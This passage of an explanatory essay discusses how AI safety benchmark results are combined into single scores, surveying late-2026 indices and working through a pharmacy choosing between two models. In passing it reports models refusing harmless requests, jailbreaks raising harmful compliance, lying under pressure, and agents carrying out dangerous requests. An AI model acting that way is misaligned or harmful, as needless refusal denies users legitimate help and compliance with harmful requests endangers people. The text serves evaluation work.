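Only the mathematics score is worth reporting by itself. In science, the total score is a better guide to a candidate's ability than the science score. Combining the subject score with the total works best in every subject, and for the fictional candidate it gives an estimate of about 14.4.

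Subscores often fail to meet this criterion. In a survey of 25 real tests, 16 had no subscore that met it. Simulations suggested that, to do so, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the others below about 0.85, after correction for measurement error. Short subscores also produce false strengths and weaknesses. Of 384 people who got 8 of 10 in mathematics and 4 of 10 in science on one short form of the teachers' exam, only 68% did better in mathematics than in science on an equivalent form.

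Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, reduced the criterion to an approximation:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × r₁ − 0.67 × r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's measurement reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. The subscore is worth reporting if the value is above 1.

The formula comes from simulated exams for people, so it is only a rough guide for language models. If r₂ is 0.785, the correlation between the direct and contextual factors in HarmBench, a separate contextual score would need a measurement reliability above about 0.74. A copyright score, with a correlation of about 0.6, would need only 0.5. Tests with 100 items may well reach both levels across all 81 models. Measurement reliability is lower among a few similar top models, so a subscore that is useful for the full leaderboard may be mostly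 noise among them.

A behavior can still be important when its subscore fails. If an abstention score is too noisy to report, the total score can replace it only if the total contains good information about abstention. The remedy is to write more abstention items.

### The case for one number

A buyer who has to pick one model from 17 separate results will still weight them, but privately and perhaps inconsistently. Others can at least criticize published weights. A long list of results also makes it easier for developers to advertise whichever one they win.

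A single aggregate score is also more stable. If five benchmark scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the standard error of their mean is 0.9 points. On the short forms of the teachers' exam, the science score on one form correlated at 0.42 with the science score on another and at 0.50 with the total score on that other form, so the total predicted science performance better than the science score did. Ai2 found that a plain average can rank models slightly better than a two-dimensional method. The average also takes much less computation and is easy to check.

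These are good arguments for combining scores from similar tests. They are weaker when the scores are nearly unrelated, as those for refusal strictness and truthfulness were in the study of eight safety benchmarks. Even a stable average of the two can mislead a buyer who cares mainly about one.

A total over unrelated traits is sometimes exactly what one needs. If an insurer can put a price on each kind of failure, the expected loss is the sum of each failure's price times its frequency, however many traits there are. The weights are then justified because they come from the costs.

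### Aggregate safety scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the AILuminate grades. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an Alignment Index based on European law and human rights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, released a safety leaderboard for agents on December 3, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

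| Score | Overall result | Practices it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Mean of refusal and compliance rates, with more weight on refusal | Groups results by behavior and gives a reason for the weights |
| HELM Safety | Plain mean of five benchmarks | Separate benchmark scores |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | Plain mean of six tests | Names the behavior that each test covers |
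| AILuminate | Grade on five levels | Separate grade for each hazard |
| EuroSafeAI Alignment Index | Plain mean of four dimensions | Separate score for each dimension |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Overall grade for each company | Separate grades in six domains |
| FORTRESS | Two scores | Separate scores for risk and over-refusal |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Results by hazard | Separate scores |
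| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | Ranking by how well safeguards resist attack | Minimum standard |
| Arena's agent leaderboard | Share of dangerous requests carried out | Covers only one behavior |

Artificial Analysis gives the clearest defence of its weights. Its index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse material and chemical weapons, and it gives refusals more weight because these harms are so serious. It deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgment or context. But the weighting favours models that refuse indiscriminately. If refusal had twice the weight of compliance in an ordinary mean, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100 and one that answered everything would score 33. The index also doesn't cover abstention or truthfulness, so its "safety" score measures less than readers might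 expect.

The Risk Index, on which lower scores are safer, combines much less similar things, including refusal of virology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, deliberate lying under pressure, and miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. The calibration part can improve just because a model knows more, as expected calibration error does. If the index directly uses the gap between confidence and accuracy, a drop in that gap from 70 points to 20 lowers the average over six tests by about 8 points, even if the model is no better at recognizing its own errors. But capability doesn't determine the result, since Gemini 3 Pro was ninth on the Risk Index when it led nearly all the capability benchmarks.

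AILuminate grades a system mainly by comparing it with a reference made from two small open-weight models, so a "Good" grade is relative to those models' performance. MLCommons tests twelve hazards and has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks. The separation matters because Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts, including several graded "Good" or "Very Good". MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises users not to rely on the benchmark alone.

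The top four companies in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking would stay in the same order whatever positive weights its six domains were given. Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as high as Meta's. The order of fourth and fifth place does depend on the weights, because Z.ai, in fifth, has a C− for current harms, while Meta has a D−. Z.ai would overtake Meta if current harms counted for more than about 44% of the overall score and the other five domains shared the rest equally.

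Even a score for one behavior depends on how repeated runs are counted. Arena gave each of 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs, but they did so at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. The 15% figure suits a company worried about occasional misuse, and the 28.8% figure suits one that expects people to keep trying.

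### Comparing two models for a stated use

Suppose a pharmacy chain has to choose between models A and B for a public chat assistant, starting with only the invented scores above.

1. List the failures that matter and estimate how often users will give the model a chance to commit them. The chain expects that of every 100,000 requests, 100 will seek help with something harmful, 1,000 will be harmless but sound harmful, and 2,000 will rest on a misconception.

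2. Test the product as customers will use it, with the same instructions, filters and thinking mode. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety filters, so its results may not apply to a company that adds one. The kind of attack matters too. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku beat GPT-4o mini by 0.913 to 0.849 on plain HarmBench requests, but lost by 0.625 to 0.765 when an automated jailbreak accompanied them.

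3. Group the tests that measure the same trait, so that three refusal tests count once. If possible, include two tests of each trait with different scoring methods.

4. Set floors for the failures that nothing can make up for, and drop any model that clearly falls below them.

5. Look for dominance, and check that each lead reappears on fresh items and is larger than error would produce. If one model dominates, the comparison is over.

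6. Otherwise, multiply the number of requests of each kind by the failure rate and by the harm that one failure does. The product of the first and last of these is the weight for that trait.

Neither A nor B dominates, so the chain has to count failures:

| Failures per 100,000 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with a harmful request | 5 | 25 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 550 | 300 |
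| Repeats a misconception | 1,000 | 700 |

A prevents 20 harmful replies but produces 250 more needless refusals and 300 more false answers. If the chain considers a false answer as bad as five needless refusals, A's extra failures equal 250 + 5 × 300 = 1,750 refusals. A is therefore the better choice only if one harmful reply is worse than about 88 needless refusals. If the chain thinks it is thousands of times worse, A is clearly better, and small errors in the estimates don't matter. If it can't say whether the figure is 50 or 150, the scores aren't enough to decide between the models, and it could reasonably pick the cheaper one or collect more data.

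An internal tool that only the chain's pharmacists can use might get one harmful request per 100,000 instead of 100. A harmful reply would then have to be worse than 8,750 needless refusals for A to be the better choice, so B is probably better there. Benchmark items are usually harder than everyday requests, so before signing a contract the chain should replace these failure rates with rates measured on a sample of its own customers' questions.
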